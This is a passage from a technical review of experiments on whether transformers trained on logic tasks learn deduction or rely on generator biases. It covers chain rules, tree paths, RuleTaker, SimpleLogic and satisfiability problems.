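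Spare capacity does not by itself make a network memorise. Morris and colleagues describe language models as memorising until they are full and only then generalising. But Song and Ye found that small networks trained on division modulo a prime number learned the general method straight away, even though they had enough room to store all the training labels. According to Song and Ye, a network shows no memorisation phase if it can learn the general method in fewer epochs than it needs to store the labels. Larger networks do show one because they store the same labels faster. By this explanation, answer-only training on the chain task let the network store the labels faster than it could learn deduction. The formula that Song and Ye fitted to their own networks suggests that memorising the 150,000 labels would take around 70 epochs, although nobody has checked that it applies to this task.

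### How much the failed runs prove

Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that binary supervision does not seem to be enough to make the network deduce. That is a fair conclusion for the settings they tried, but it does not show that answer-only training can never teach the task.

They do not report how many runs failed or how long training continued after the network had fitted its examples. If answer-only training succeeded in one run out of twenty, a handful of attempts would probably miss it. A longer run might also have ended in grokking, a jump in accuracy on new examples long after a network has fitted the training set. The network could also have brought its error down to zero by memorising the fixed set of 150,000 problems, although the generator could have supplied new ones at every step. Abbe and colleagues trained on fresh examples throughout, and their network failed on the cycle task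 only when the two vertices were seven or more edges apart. The longest chain here has five rules. Other researchers have since obtained correct direct answers to deduction problems by changing the data or the training target.

The comparison changes both the training and the output at test time. Written steps also supply more supervision per example, which might alone explain the result.

A rough count can check the suspicion for the chain task. A written chain contains at most ten letters, each drawn from 20 possibilities and so carrying up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Including the verdict, a full target carries at most about 44 bits, against one bit for the answer alone. The 3,072 examples with steps therefore add up to at most 136,000 bits, and the 150,000 answer-only examples to 150,000. So the answer-only network received no less supervision in total, but in a less useful form. Each letter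 of a written chain depends on a single rule and on what the network has just written, whereas the verdict on its own can depend on five rules at once. Abbe and colleagues' globality degree measures this difference.

### A network that counted letters

Earlier in the project, Maltoni and Ferrara had trained an answer-only network on 36,864 examples, and it had appeared to succeed. The network had two layers with two heads each and feed-forward networks. Its success surprised them, and they found no induction heads when they looked inside it. Further tests showed that it had learned to count the different letters in the prompt.

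The generator used at the time made this possible because all its positive examples used all five rules, and it added the extra letter only in negative examples, to break the chain. A positive example such as A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E, E → F with the query A → F contains the six letters from A to F, while every negative example contains a seventh. The network can therefore label every example correctly from the number of letters, without tracking which letter leads to which.

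An in-distribution test could not have exposed this. Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a network with written steps under the same flawed set-up, and it behaved much like the one with induction heads described above. The networks trained with and without written steps could both have counted letters. But counting gives only the last character of a written chain, so a network that has to write the chain must still learn to follow the rules.

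The final generator removes most of this bias. The article does not give this generator's letter counts, but they follow from the procedure in the appendix.

| Generator | Kind of example | Different letters |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Positive | 6 |
| Earlier | Negative | 7 |
| Final | Positive, chain of one to four rules | 7 |
| Final | Positive, chain of five rules | 6 |
| Final | Negative | 7 |

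In the example with the query A → K, the rules D → E and E → F play no part in the proof but still contribute D, E and F, which brings the total to seven. Only when the chain uses all five rules is there no unused rule left to hold a seventh letter. (The appendix says that the query of a positive example ends at the extra letter. That works only if the extra letter replaced a conclusion. When it replaced a condition, one of the article's own examples ends the query at the last letter reached. The counts are the same in both cases.)

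The five-rule positives still contain a little of the old clue. If the generator uses every permitted break equally often, they make up one positive example in eight, and answering "true" only when there are six letters would score about 56%. A different clue is slightly stronger. In two of the ten ways to break the chain, one letter of the query appears in none of the rules, which never happens in a positive example. A network that answered "false" only in those cases would score 60%. This is a weaker form of the node-degree shortcut that Abbe and colleagues found in their networks. Maltoni and Ferrara describe the accuracy of their six-layer network on new examples as close to a random guess, so it seems to have made little use even of this clue. Networks trained only on answers do not always learn the shortcut available in the data, and once a network has memorised its training labels,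 little error is left to push it towards a weak clue.

The comparison between generators is not perfectly controlled, because the network that failed was also larger and was trained on more examples, with positive chains of varying length. If the first network had really been deducing, though, most of these changes should have made learning easier.

### Paths in a tree

The second task comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024). The input lists, in shuffled order, the links of a binary tree with 16 numbered nodes, then gives a leaf and the root. The network has to write the path of up to 15 links from the root to the leaf. Each link from a parent to a child works like a rule with one condition, so the path is a proof that the leaf follows from the root.

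The task is hard because the path runs from the root to the leaf. A parent can have two children, so on the way down the network must know which child leads to the leaf. Going up involves no choice, because each child has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) states that, in such trees, finding the path from the root requires first finding the path from the leaf. A network that has to begin its output at the root must therefore do most of the computation internally before it writes anything.

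Maltoni and Ferrara call this vertical reasoning, because it runs up through the layers, and contrast it with horizontal reasoning, which runs along the written tokens. In one experiment, they gave the tree task to the kind of two-layer network that had learned the chain task. It reached only 54% on new trees after 50 epochs when it had to write the paths from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two epochs when it had to write the same paths from leaf to root. Written steps help a shallow network when each one can be worked out from the one before.

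A six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters learned to write the paths from the root by climbing up from the leaf internally. Whether it learned "with written steps" depends on the definition. Brinkmann and colleagues present the task as reasoning without a chain of thought, since the network has to reason through several steps for each token it writes. Maltoni and Ferrara count the path as a chain of thought because the training target contains every node on it. The written path doesn't help the network at test time with the first node, which is usually the hardest, so its effect on that node must come from training.

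### The order of the node numbers

To make an answer-only version of the tree problem, Maltoni and Ferrara removed one link from each tree and asked whether the leaf was still reachable from the root. The answer was 0 if the missing link lay on the path between them and 1 if it lay on another branch. The six-layer network reached between 80% and 90% accuracy after 50 epochs. This was odd, because answer-only training had failed on the chain problem, and the tree problem is a more general version of it.

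The explanation lay in the 150,000 trees, which they had taken from the published data of Brinkmann and colleagues, who describe them as drawn uniformly at random. According to Maltoni and Ferrara, however, the program that generated them first builds the main path from randomly chosen nodes, then attaches the remaining nodes in order from lowest to highest number. Away from the main path, a child therefore always has a higher number than its parent. A link from a higher number to a lower one, such as 9 → 4, can start only at a node on the main path.

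Maltoni and Ferrara do not work out exactly how the network used this, but a network could do so by comparing two numbers, without any navigation. Removing a link leaves one node besides the root without a parent. If that node has a child with a lower number, it must be on the main path, so the missing link was too, and the answer is 0. Because the nodes of the main path are in random order, the next node down has the lower number about half the time, so this comparison would detect a good share of the broken paths.

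When Maltoni and Ferrara removed the bias from the generator, accuracy after 50 epochs fell to between 50% and 60%. Even the few points above chance may not come from navigation, because a missing link directly above the leaf is visible without following any path. The fall is good evidence that the network had relied on the numbering, because this time the change to the data targeted only that feature. Unlike the tests for letter counting, it does not show what the network computed.

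The bias does less damage to the original study. Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the path-writing experiments without it and confirmed Brinkmann and colleagues' findings about how the network works. However, they questioned the reported accuracy of 99.7% on 15,000 unseen trees. Brinkmann and colleagues describe this figure as the share of paths that were entirely correct, but Maltoni and Ferrara found that the published code counts correct tokens, which is a less strict standard.

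### Written steps as a curriculum

It is unclear why the same architecture learned to write the path from root to leaf but failed to learn to answer whether the two are connected. Writing the first node of the path requires the network to determine which child of the root leads to the leaf, much as the reachability question requires it to determine whether the root connects to the leaf at all. In both tasks, it must cover the whole distance in one pass, before it has written anything that could help.

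Maltoni and Ferrara explain this with curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy problems before hard ones. Each path contains both easy and hard problems, even though nobody sorted the examples. The last node is next to the one before it and takes one look-up to predict, the node before that takes two, and so on back to the root. The network can learn to predict the late nodes first and then extend the same mechanism to greater distances. Paths also differ in length between trees, which adds a second range of difficulty.

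The order in which the network learned fits this view. When given the correct earlier nodes, as in training, it predicted nodes close to the leaf much more accurately than distant ones after one epoch, but the difference had largely gone by the tenth. When it had to write whole paths unaided, it managed only very short ones after the first epoch, but by the tenth it also handled longer ones reliably. After the second epoch, it did worst on medium-length paths. Maltoni and Ferrara attribute this to the shape of the trees. A path with 15 links uses all 16 nodes, so the tree has no side branches, while trees with medium-length paths have more branches and require more decisions.

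The fact that the networks learned easy cases first does not prove that these made the hard ones learnable, since most training shows some such order. The range from short problems to long ones cannot explain the contrast with answer-only training, because the networks trained only on answers also had that range, in both the reachability problems and the chains of the first task, and still failed. If written paths provide a curriculum that answer-only training lacks, it must lie within each path.

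The amount of supervision is also harder to rule out as an explanation here than in the chain task. Maltoni and Ferrara used 150,000 trees, and a path of ten links gives the network ten targets, while the reachability question gives it one. The written paths therefore provide both an easier start and several times as many targets, and the experiments do not separate these two effects. Training the six-layer network to write only the first node of each path would help separate them. It would keep the hard choice at the root and the variety of path lengths, but remove the easier targets further down and leave one target per tree.

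## Testing on differently sampled problems with the same logic

Maltoni and Ferrara traced the letter count and the node numbering to flaws in two generators. A transfer test can show that a network depends on a feature like these before anyone has identified the feature. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on definite clauses, in response to earlier claims that transformers can learn to emulate a reasoner.

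### What the RuleTaker networks achieved

Clark and colleagues called the networks they trained on their English problems RuleTaker, and later studies also use the name for the data. Each problem has up to 16 facts and 9 rules. The five datasets have 100,000 examples each and differ in the maximum depth a question can need (0, 1, 2, 3 or 5). Half of the answers are "true", and no set of facts and rules appears in both the training and test data. Clark and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa-large on each dataset, and every copy scored at least 99% on new examples from its own dataset. They then tested all five copies on the dataset with questions up to depth 5.

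| Greatest depth in training | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 57.9% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.0% | 36.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The network trained up to depth 3 scored 97.6% at depth 5, two steps beyond anything in its training data. This is the main evidence that it had learned a general procedure. However, the score should be compared with a baseline of about 89%, not 50%, because nearly all questions at depth 5 concern provable facts. (The labels still balance, because some questions assert a fact and others deny it.) The baseline comes from the network trained only on depth 0, which had learned to treat every fact not listed in the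 problem as unprovable. It was wrong on 88.8% of depth-5 questions, so presuming instead that the fact is provable would score about 89%. A network that always presumed this would fail on shallow questions, so the presumption can't explain the results at every depth, but the deep questions barely test the ability to recognise that a proof fails.

Clark and colleagues also checked whether the network's answers depend on the right sentences. They took provable questions without negation and deleted one sentence at a time. If the sentence was essential to every proof, the correct answer changed from "true" to "false". Among about 20,500 such deletions where the original answer had been right, the network changed its answer in 81%. Forward chaining would change it every time. Each deletion produces a near-minimal pair, where counting helps little because the problem loses only one of about 19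 sentences.

Another test used handwritten rules. On the largest set, about an electrical circuit, the network trained up to depth 5 scored 76.7%, while the one trained up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the failures involved a statement that is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions do not hold. Clark and colleagues suggest that this may be because their generator rarely produces similar cases. The errors resemble those of Abbe and colleagues' network, which mostly checked whether the starting statement appears as a condition and the query as a conclusion.

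The paper claims only that the networks reliably emulate the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and it leaves open whether they are "reasoning". Except for the hand-written rules and some problems paraphrased by crowdworkers, all its test problems came from the same generator as the training data.

### SimpleLogic and two ways to sample it

SimpleLogic removes most of what could complicate such a test. Each problem contains between 5 and 30 different statements, at least one fact, and at most four times as many rules as statements. The sentences follow a fixed template. In one example, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query asks whether she is dull. Three of the dozens of rules, "If lonely, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull", give a proof of depth 3 that she is.

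Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would produce almost no variety. There are vastly more large problems than small ones, so over 99.99% of the draws would have 30 statements and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other sampling methods. Rule-Priority (RP) chooses the rules first and lets them determine the answer:

1. Draw the number of statements, then the numbers of rules and facts, each evenly from its permitted range.
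2. Build each rule from one to three random conditions and a random conclusion that is not among them.
3. Choose the facts and the query at random from the statements.
4. Compute the label by forward chaining.

Label-Priority (LP) goes the other way, from the answers to the rules:

1. Draw the statements, divide them into layers and give each one a random label, true or false.
2. For each statement above the first layer, add a rule that concludes it from one to three statements with the same label in the layer below.
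3. Add random rules until the problem has enough, but reject any that would derive a false statement from true ones.
4. Make the true statements of the first layer the facts, and pick a random query, whose label is already known.

Suppose the first layer holds A (true) and B (false), and the second holds C (true) and D (false). LP adds the rules A → C and B → D, may add A ∧ D → C, and rejects A → D. The only fact is A. Every true statement is a fact or follows from true statements in the layer below, and no rule derives a false statement from true ones, so forward chaining would give the same labels. D is false but has a supporting rule, just as C does. They differ only in the first layer, where A is a fact and B is not. In RP, it is only by chance that an unprovable statement has a chain of supporting rules with no fact at its start.

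Zhang and colleagues stress that both methods cover the whole problem space, meaning that every problem has some chance of being selected. (Taken literally, their pseudocode for LP leaves out a few, such as a bare chain of four rules over five statements, which would need more layers than it allows.) Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the study, puts the size of the space at about 10³⁶⁰ problems in his 2023 talk about it, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?* Any training set can contain only a tiny fraction of these problems, and which ones it contains depends heavily on the sampling method.

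Each dataset held 80,000 problems at each depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 in total, which Zhang and colleagues split into training, validation and test parts. They give half these numbers in the 2023 conference version. The smaller total fits the released data, which *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) describes as three sets of 280,000 problems. It fits less well with the computing costs, which Zhang and colleagues calculate for the larger size in both versions. The accuracy figures are the same in both.

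### Near-perfect scores that do not transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT-base model on RP, one on LP and one on a mixture of the two. For the model trained on the mixture, they also made a new test set, LP\*, by adjusting LP so that provable statements tend to have more alternative proofs.

| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP\* |
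|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 66.9% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 53.0% | 99.8% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 99.9% | 54.2% | 99.4% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 90.4% | 99.7% | 59.5% | 98.8% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 75.0% | 99.7% | 65.6% | 98.1% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 95.5% | 57.3% | 99.0% | 69.2% | 95.6% | 55.2% |

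Each network does very well on new problems from its own source, so none of them has merely memorised its training examples. But the RP network's accuracy falls to 57.3% on LP problems of depth 6, and the LP network's falls to 53.0% on RP problems of depth 2. A network trained on both sources does well on both, but fails on LP\*, which differs only slightly from LP. None of the trained networks can therefore have fully learned forward chaining, whereas the hand-built BERT would solve all of these problems.

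The LP network's scores on RP rise from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, although deeper problems ought to be harder. Enström and colleagues noticed that the share of unprovable queries in SimpleLogic grows with depth, which may explain the rise. A network that tends to answer "false" would score higher as that share grows, without solving any more problems. The changing share also makes 50% an unreliable estimate of the score from guessing at a given depth. RuleTaker has the opposite imbalance, towards provable facts.

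Enström and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment with the same settings and random seeds. The RP network again failed on deep LP problems, with 50.0% at depth 6, and the LP network again did badly on RP from depth 2 onwards. But at depth 1, the LP network scored 92.5% on RP, compared with 66.9% in the original. The overall failure is therefore reproducible, but individual scores can shift by 25 percentage points. Enström and colleagues attribute such differences to hardware and other technical factors.

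In their conference version, Zhang and colleagues report similar behaviour in another architecture, T5, a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder. Van den Broeck expects that bigger transformers won't help, because the existing ones are already 99% accurate. Training does have little error left to correct at that accuracy, but a larger network might reach it by a different procedure. Only a transfer test on larger networks could rule that out.

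Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, tested for transfer between RuleTaker and SimpleLogic. They trained RoBERTa-large on one collection, froze it, and trained only a small new output layer on the other. After training on RuleTaker, the frozen network scored 62.9% on SimpleLogic, hardly more than the 61.2% of a RoBERTa-large that had never trained on logic. From SimpleLogic to RuleTaker, the corresponding scores were 51.0% and 50.0%. These results are weaker evidence than the RP and LP results because the collections differ in wording and kind of rule as well as sampling, and because a frozen network may contain useful intermediate results that the new layer cannot extract. A network without training on deduction presumably cannot chain rules, so the 61.2% more likely reflects some surface property of SimpleLogic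 problems, such as their length.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, and their main example is the number of rules. In RP, 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules have the answer "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The correlation follows from the monotonicity of entailment, which means that adding rules or facts never makes a provable query unprovable.

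This property leads to a correlation between the number of rules and whether the query is provable. If a generator keeps the statements, facts and query of each problem fixed and adds random rules one at a time, the share of provable queries never falls, and it rises whenever a new rule completes a proof. In RP the number of statements also varies between problems, so the rise is only roughly steady.

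This argument assumes that the generator adds rules without regard to the answer. LP's generator does take the answer into account, yet Zhang and colleagues found that "true" becomes more common as the number of rules grows, both in LP and under uniform sampling. The curve has a different shape in each case, so a network that has learned how the number of rules relates to the answer in RP will get some LP problems wrong.

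The correlation can be avoided in special cases. Every problem in Maltoni and Ferrara's chain task has five rules, so the number of rules carries no information about the answer. Monotonicity also fails if rules can contain negation and "not A" holds whenever nothing proves A, as in half of the RuleTaker data. Adding the fact A can then invalidate a proof that relies on "not A".

Other features follow from similar reasoning. Facts behave like rules without conditions, so more facts also make a proof more likely. Long rules, on the other hand, are harder to apply, because all their conditions must hold. Zhang and colleagues capture this with a measure they call the branching factor,

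b = (f + total length of all rules) / (f + r),

where f is the number of facts, r is the number of rules, and the length of a rule is the number of statements in it, including its conclusion. (Leaving out the conclusion would limit b to 2.59 for problems with 15 facts and 58 rules, below the values that the paper examines for them.) The example problem at the start, with the facts A and B, has five rules of lengths 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3. Its branching factor is (2 + 12) / (2 + 5) = 2. In RP, the share of provable queries falls as b rises. Rule length is not the only reason, because b also rises when a problem has few facts for its number of rules.

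A network could also combine features, such as the number of rules and the branching factor. Zhang and colleagues infer that there are countless such features, including some too complicated for a person to write down. This is plausible, but their experiments alter only the number of rules.

### What it costs to balance a feature

A feature stops being useful for guessing if, at each of its values, half of the problems are true and half false. One way to get there is to generate too many problems and discard the surplus. Suppose N problems share a value of the feature, and a fraction p of them, more than half, are true. Balancing keeps all (1 − p)N false problems and equally many true ones, which leaves 2(1 − p)N. For each problem kept, the generator must therefore produce

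k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

problems. (If most are false, p takes the place of 1 − p.) For the RP problems with 80 rules, p = 0.927 gives k ≈ 6.8, and only 339 of 2,322 problems remain.

Discarding only as many problems as necessary would change the proportions of problems with different numbers of rules. Among the problems with 38 rules, which are almost balanced already, 6,822 of 6,860 would remain, and they would outnumber those with 80 rules by about 20 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. To keep the original proportions, Zhang and colleagues discard the same fraction of every group, so the most lopsided group determines how many problems they have to generate overall. To balance all problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of RP, they generated 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they kept, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Going up to 110 rules would require generating more than 100 times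 as many as they keep, which by the formula means that over 99.5% of the problems in the most lopsided group have the same answer.

Combinations of features require even more oversampling. The table compares the formula's results with the paper's oversampling factors for three increasingly specific groups of RP problems.

| Group | Share true (p) | k from the formula | k in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
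| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, b between 2.65 and 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The formula reproduces the paper's values except in the first row, where it differs by 0.1. These values are lower limits for balancing the whole dataset, because other groups may be even more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many features jointly is computationally infeasible.

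That conclusion holds for one method, which generates problems at random and discards most of them. Building minimal pairs avoids this waste. Replacing one letter in a rule can reverse the answer without changing the number of facts, the number of rules or the length of any rule, so a dataset made of such pairs is balanced on all three features and on any combination of them. But the editing may introduce its own bias. Maltoni and Ferrara's earlier generator broke chains by inserting an extra letter, and their network learned to count letters.

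### Training on the balanced set

Zhang and colleagues call the set balanced up to 80 rules RP_b. It is the same size as RP and has nearly the same distribution of rule counts. They compared a BERT trained on RP_b with the one trained on RP, and Enström and colleagues repeated the comparison. The accuracies at depth 6 were as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
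| RP | RP | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| RP | RP_b | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| RP | LP | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| RP_b | RP | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| RP_b | RP_b | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| RP_b | LP | 68.1% | 57.2% |

The RP network loses 7.2 points when the test changes from RP to RP_b. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues write that this "can only be explained by" its use of the number of rules. They rightly drop "only" in the conference version. The network trained on RP_b, where counting rules would have helped much less, also scores 2.6 points lower on RP_b than on RP, so RP_b may contain harder problems. At 80 rules, for instance, balancing raises the share of unprovable queries from 7.3% to 50%, and to recognise one, a network must rule out every route to the query.

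The RP_b network gives a rough estimate of how much of the RP network's drop comes from the problems being harder. If the harder problems lower the accuracy of both networks by the same 2.6 points, then 4.6 of the 7.2 points are left for the number of rules. Alternatively, they may multiply both networks' error rates by the same factor. The RP_b network's error rate rises from 3.0% to 5.6%, and the same proportional increase would take the RP network from 4.5% to 8.4%. It reaches 11.7%, which leaves 3.3 points. The same two calculations on the replication give 4.0 and 3.1 points. So the RP network probably does use the number of rules, but that accounts for only about half to two thirds of the drop. This estimate also assumes that the RP_b network's own loss comes from difficulty, when it could partly come from other features that are more informative in RP.

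The RP network answers 88.3% of RP_b problems correctly at the greatest depth. The number of rules doesn't help with most of these problems, so the network isn't mainly counting rules.

Balancing also improved transfer. Accuracy on LP rose from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6 and from 75.0% to 81.3% at depth 5. In the replication, the gains were 7.2 and 7.0 points. The improvement is probably real because it appeared both times, but it is about as large as the variation between attempts, since the replication's RP_b network did no better at depth 6 than the original RP network. In the original, the RP_b network still scored 26 points lower on LP than on problems from its own source. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the remaining statistical features, but they did not test this by removing any others.

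### No deduction, or deduction that stops early

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". Their results establish this if reasoning means the complete procedure for SimpleLogic, but not that the networks never chain rules. The RP network scored at least 96% on LP up to depth 3, where the relation between the features and the answers had changed. It may therefore have learned to chain a few rules and to guess when that was not enough.

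A simple model indicates how far such an ability might reach. If a network solves a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. For the RP network on LP, this gives s = 92% at depth 3, 81% at depth 4, 50% at depth 5 and 15% at depth 6. On RP itself, s is 91% at depth 6. Most of the apparent ability at depth 6 would then depend on properties of RP that LP lacks. These estimates assume that guessing scores 50%, which is doubtful here because the share of unprovable queries changes with depth.

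The RuleTaker results offer clearer signs of a procedure that stops early. The network trained up to depth 1 scored 99.0% at depth 1 but 12.3% at depth 5, which is far below chance and almost identical to the depth-5 score of the network trained only on look-up. It behaved as if it applied one rule and then treated everything still unproved as false, as forward chaining would if cut off after one round. Such partial versions may be easy to learn because BERT has separate parameters in each layer. The hand-built BERT uses the same weights for every round of chaining, but a trained one has to learn each round separately, and only the deeper problems require the later rounds.

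High accuracy on shallow problems does not prove that a network is chaining rules. At depth 2, the LP network scored 99.9% on LP but 53.0% on RP, although two rounds of forward chaining are enough for every provable query at that depth. The RP network's good results on shallow LP problems might likewise come from a feature the two sources share. Zhang and colleagues say that the networks never reach 100% on their own source, even at low depths, as expected if they rely on features that almost never settle the answer completely. But the LP network reaches 100.0% at depths 0 and 1, and a network that had learned to chain rules imperfectly would also make a few mistakes.

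Separate scores for provable and unprovable queries would help to decide between these accounts. A network that stops chaining early and answers "false" to everything it has not proved would make nearly all its errors on provable queries. A network that relies on the number of rules would make errors on unprovable queries with many rules and on provable queries with few. A network might also chain rules for a few rounds and then fall back on statistical features, in which case its errors would correlate with the number of rules only beyond a certain depth.

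## Satisfiability, syllogisms and graph search

SimpleLogic's only rules are definite clauses, so the failures to transfer between RP and LP might be specific to that kind of rule. Other researchers have run transfer tests on networks that judge whether a set of sentences is consistent, find truth values that satisfy a formula, or pick the next vertex on a path through a graph. Many of these networks also failed, in one case even though the flaw in the training data gave no clue to the answer.

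### Easy and hard satisfiability problems

A set of statements is satisfiable if some assignment of "true" and "false" makes them all true. Deduction is a special case, because a query follows from some facts and rules exactly when adding "not the query" makes them unsatisfiable. In the earlier example with the facts A and B, adding "not E" makes the set unsatisfiable. Forward chaining can decide whether a query follows when the rules are definite clauses, but satisfiability is NP-complete if "not" can appear anywhere in a rule.

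Richardson and Sabharwal, in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, wrote such problems as rules about food, for example "If carrot and not steak then apples". Each rule concerns three statements and excludes one of the eight ways to assign truth values to them. A set of m random rules about n statements therefore leaves, on average,

2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ

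satisfying assignments. With ten statements, 20 rules leave about 71, and nearly all such sets are satisfiable. With 100 rules the average is 0.0016, so at most one set in 600 is satisfiable. Far from the middle, the number of rules thus gives away the answer. The cause is monotonicity, as in SimpleLogic.

In a range between these extremes, about half the sets are satisfiable, and the count does little to predict which ones. Richardson and Sabharwal drew most of their problems from this range, a method they call hard sampling. It avoids the discarding that made Zhang and colleagues' balanced set so hard to produce, because the generator fixes the ratio of rules to statements in advance. Other statistical features may remain.

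To measure the effect, they trained T5-large, a pretrained network with about 770 million parameters, to output only whether a set of statements is satisfiable. The training problems had ten statements, and the test problems had five to ten.

| Training problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the extremes | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| At random from a wide range | 89.7% | 78.7% |
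| Mostly from the middle range | 92.4% | 86.4% |

Hard sampling gave the best results even on easy problems. Random sampling was only slightly better than using only the extremes, as one would expect if networks mostly learn to count from easy problems. But hard problems may also be more instructive for other reasons, and the experiment did not test how the networks reached their answers.

The same paper casts doubt on the high RuleTaker scores. When Richardson and Sabharwal gave the RuleTaker problems to a conventional theorem prover, at least half needed no trial assignments, and hardly any made the prover backtrack. They then generated harder problems in the same style. The accuracy of a T5 network trained on RuleTaker fell from 97.5% to 57.7% on these, where guessing scores 50%. The drop does not show whether the network had learned forward chaining, because many of the harder problems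 require a solver to assume something, run into a contradiction and try the opposite, which forward chaining does not do.

Networks trained with hard sampling also scored lower on larger problems. One trained on sets of 5 to 12 statements scored 88.5% on hard problems with 12 statements. Its score fell to 80.7% with 20 statements, 72.7% with 30, 61.4% with 40 and 51.8% with 50.

When a problem has very few statements, a method can be exact without resembling deduction. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes a network trained on random formulas with at most five variables and ten clauses of two literals each. The network correctly classified 99.76% of new formulas from the same generator. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so a network could in principle check them all.

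### Short and long contradictions

In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) fine-tuned three pretrained networks (RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra) to classify sets of English sentences as consistent or inconsistent. In the simplest fragment, the sentences resemble "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist". Each network trained on 60,000 problems of 15 to 30 sentences. The test problems used different nouns, so memorising particular nouns could not help.

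Finding a contradiction in these sets of sentences means following a path. "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Every beekeeper is a dentist" form a path of length two from artist to dentist, which contradicts "Some artist is not a dentist". The generator kept the share of consistent sets near 50%, but this did not make the problems hard. Proving a contradiction took an average of only 3.50 sentences in sets of 15 to 30 sentences, and 3.58 in sets of 30 to 45.

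Schlegel and colleagues therefore built a harder training set, keeping only those inconsistent examples for which an automatic prover needed at least 22 lines. These are RoBERTa's results for the simplest fragment:

| Inconsistent training examples | Consistent test sets | Contradictions with short proofs (up to 12 lines) | Contradictions with long proofs (42 lines or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of 6 lines or more | 78% | 99% | 71% |
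| Proofs of 22 lines or more | 60% | 64% | 100% |

The network trained on long proofs had a perfect score on long proofs, but it classified 64% of the short contradictions and 40% of the consistent sets as inconsistent, so it could barely tell these two groups apart. The filter may itself have created a generator bias, because it removed easy examples only from the inconsistent half of the data.

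The chain length at which accuracy peaks also depends on the training data. RoBERTa did best on chains of length two after training on ordinary random problems. After training on the filtered problems, it did best on chains of length five and worse on both shorter and longer ones. Forward chaining that stops early would explain some of the RuleTaker results but not this pattern, because a procedure that completes five steps has already completed two.

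For a third kind of training data, Schlegel and colleagues planted a contradiction of chosen length in each problem and added random sentences that created no shorter one. They made consistent examples by reversing one link of the chain, which leaves the number of sentences and the vocabulary unchanged. Of the three networks, only RoBERTa learned the task. Trained on chains of two to six links, it scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten. But it scored 54% on ordinary random problems, the same as always giving the more common answer, even though the planted data covered every type of contradiction possible in the fragment.

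This weakens the main evidence that the RuleTaker networks had learned a general procedure. Clark and colleagues' network also handled deeper questions than it had seen in training, but those questions came from the same generator as the training problems. RoBERTa went further beyond its training depth, from six links to ten, without learning a method that worked on random problems.

One result does not fully fit with the others. In a richer fragment that includes verbs, as in "Every artist chases some beekeeper", networks trained on one planted pattern scored 48% on random problems, but RoBERTa scored 88% when its training also included the planted problems from the simplest fragment. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the contradictions in these random problems involve sentences without verbs, so the added data was clearly relevant. Yet RoBERTa trained on that data alone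 had failed to solve random problems in the simplest fragment. Perhaps the mixture made some peculiarity of the planted chains less useful, though nobody has tested this.

### Training data with gaps

A network can fail a transfer test even when the difference between the two sources carries no information about the answer. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained transformers to find truth values that satisfy a formula. For "not a, and either b or c", the network can output "a false, b true". The formulas have up to five variables, so there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible outputs, and on average 29% of them are correct for a given formula. The network had a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder, with about 1.8 million parameters in total, and was trained from scratch on 800,000 formulas. It reached 94% on both the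 training examples and new ones, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

The formulas came from an existing collection whose generator tended to put longer parts on the right. Operators such as "and" join two parts, and the right parts averaged 5.5 symbols against 2.7 for the left. Swapping the parts leaves the meaning unchanged for every two-part operator in the collection. Langedijk and colleagues tested the networks on mirrored formulas, then removed the bias by randomly swapping the parts half the time.

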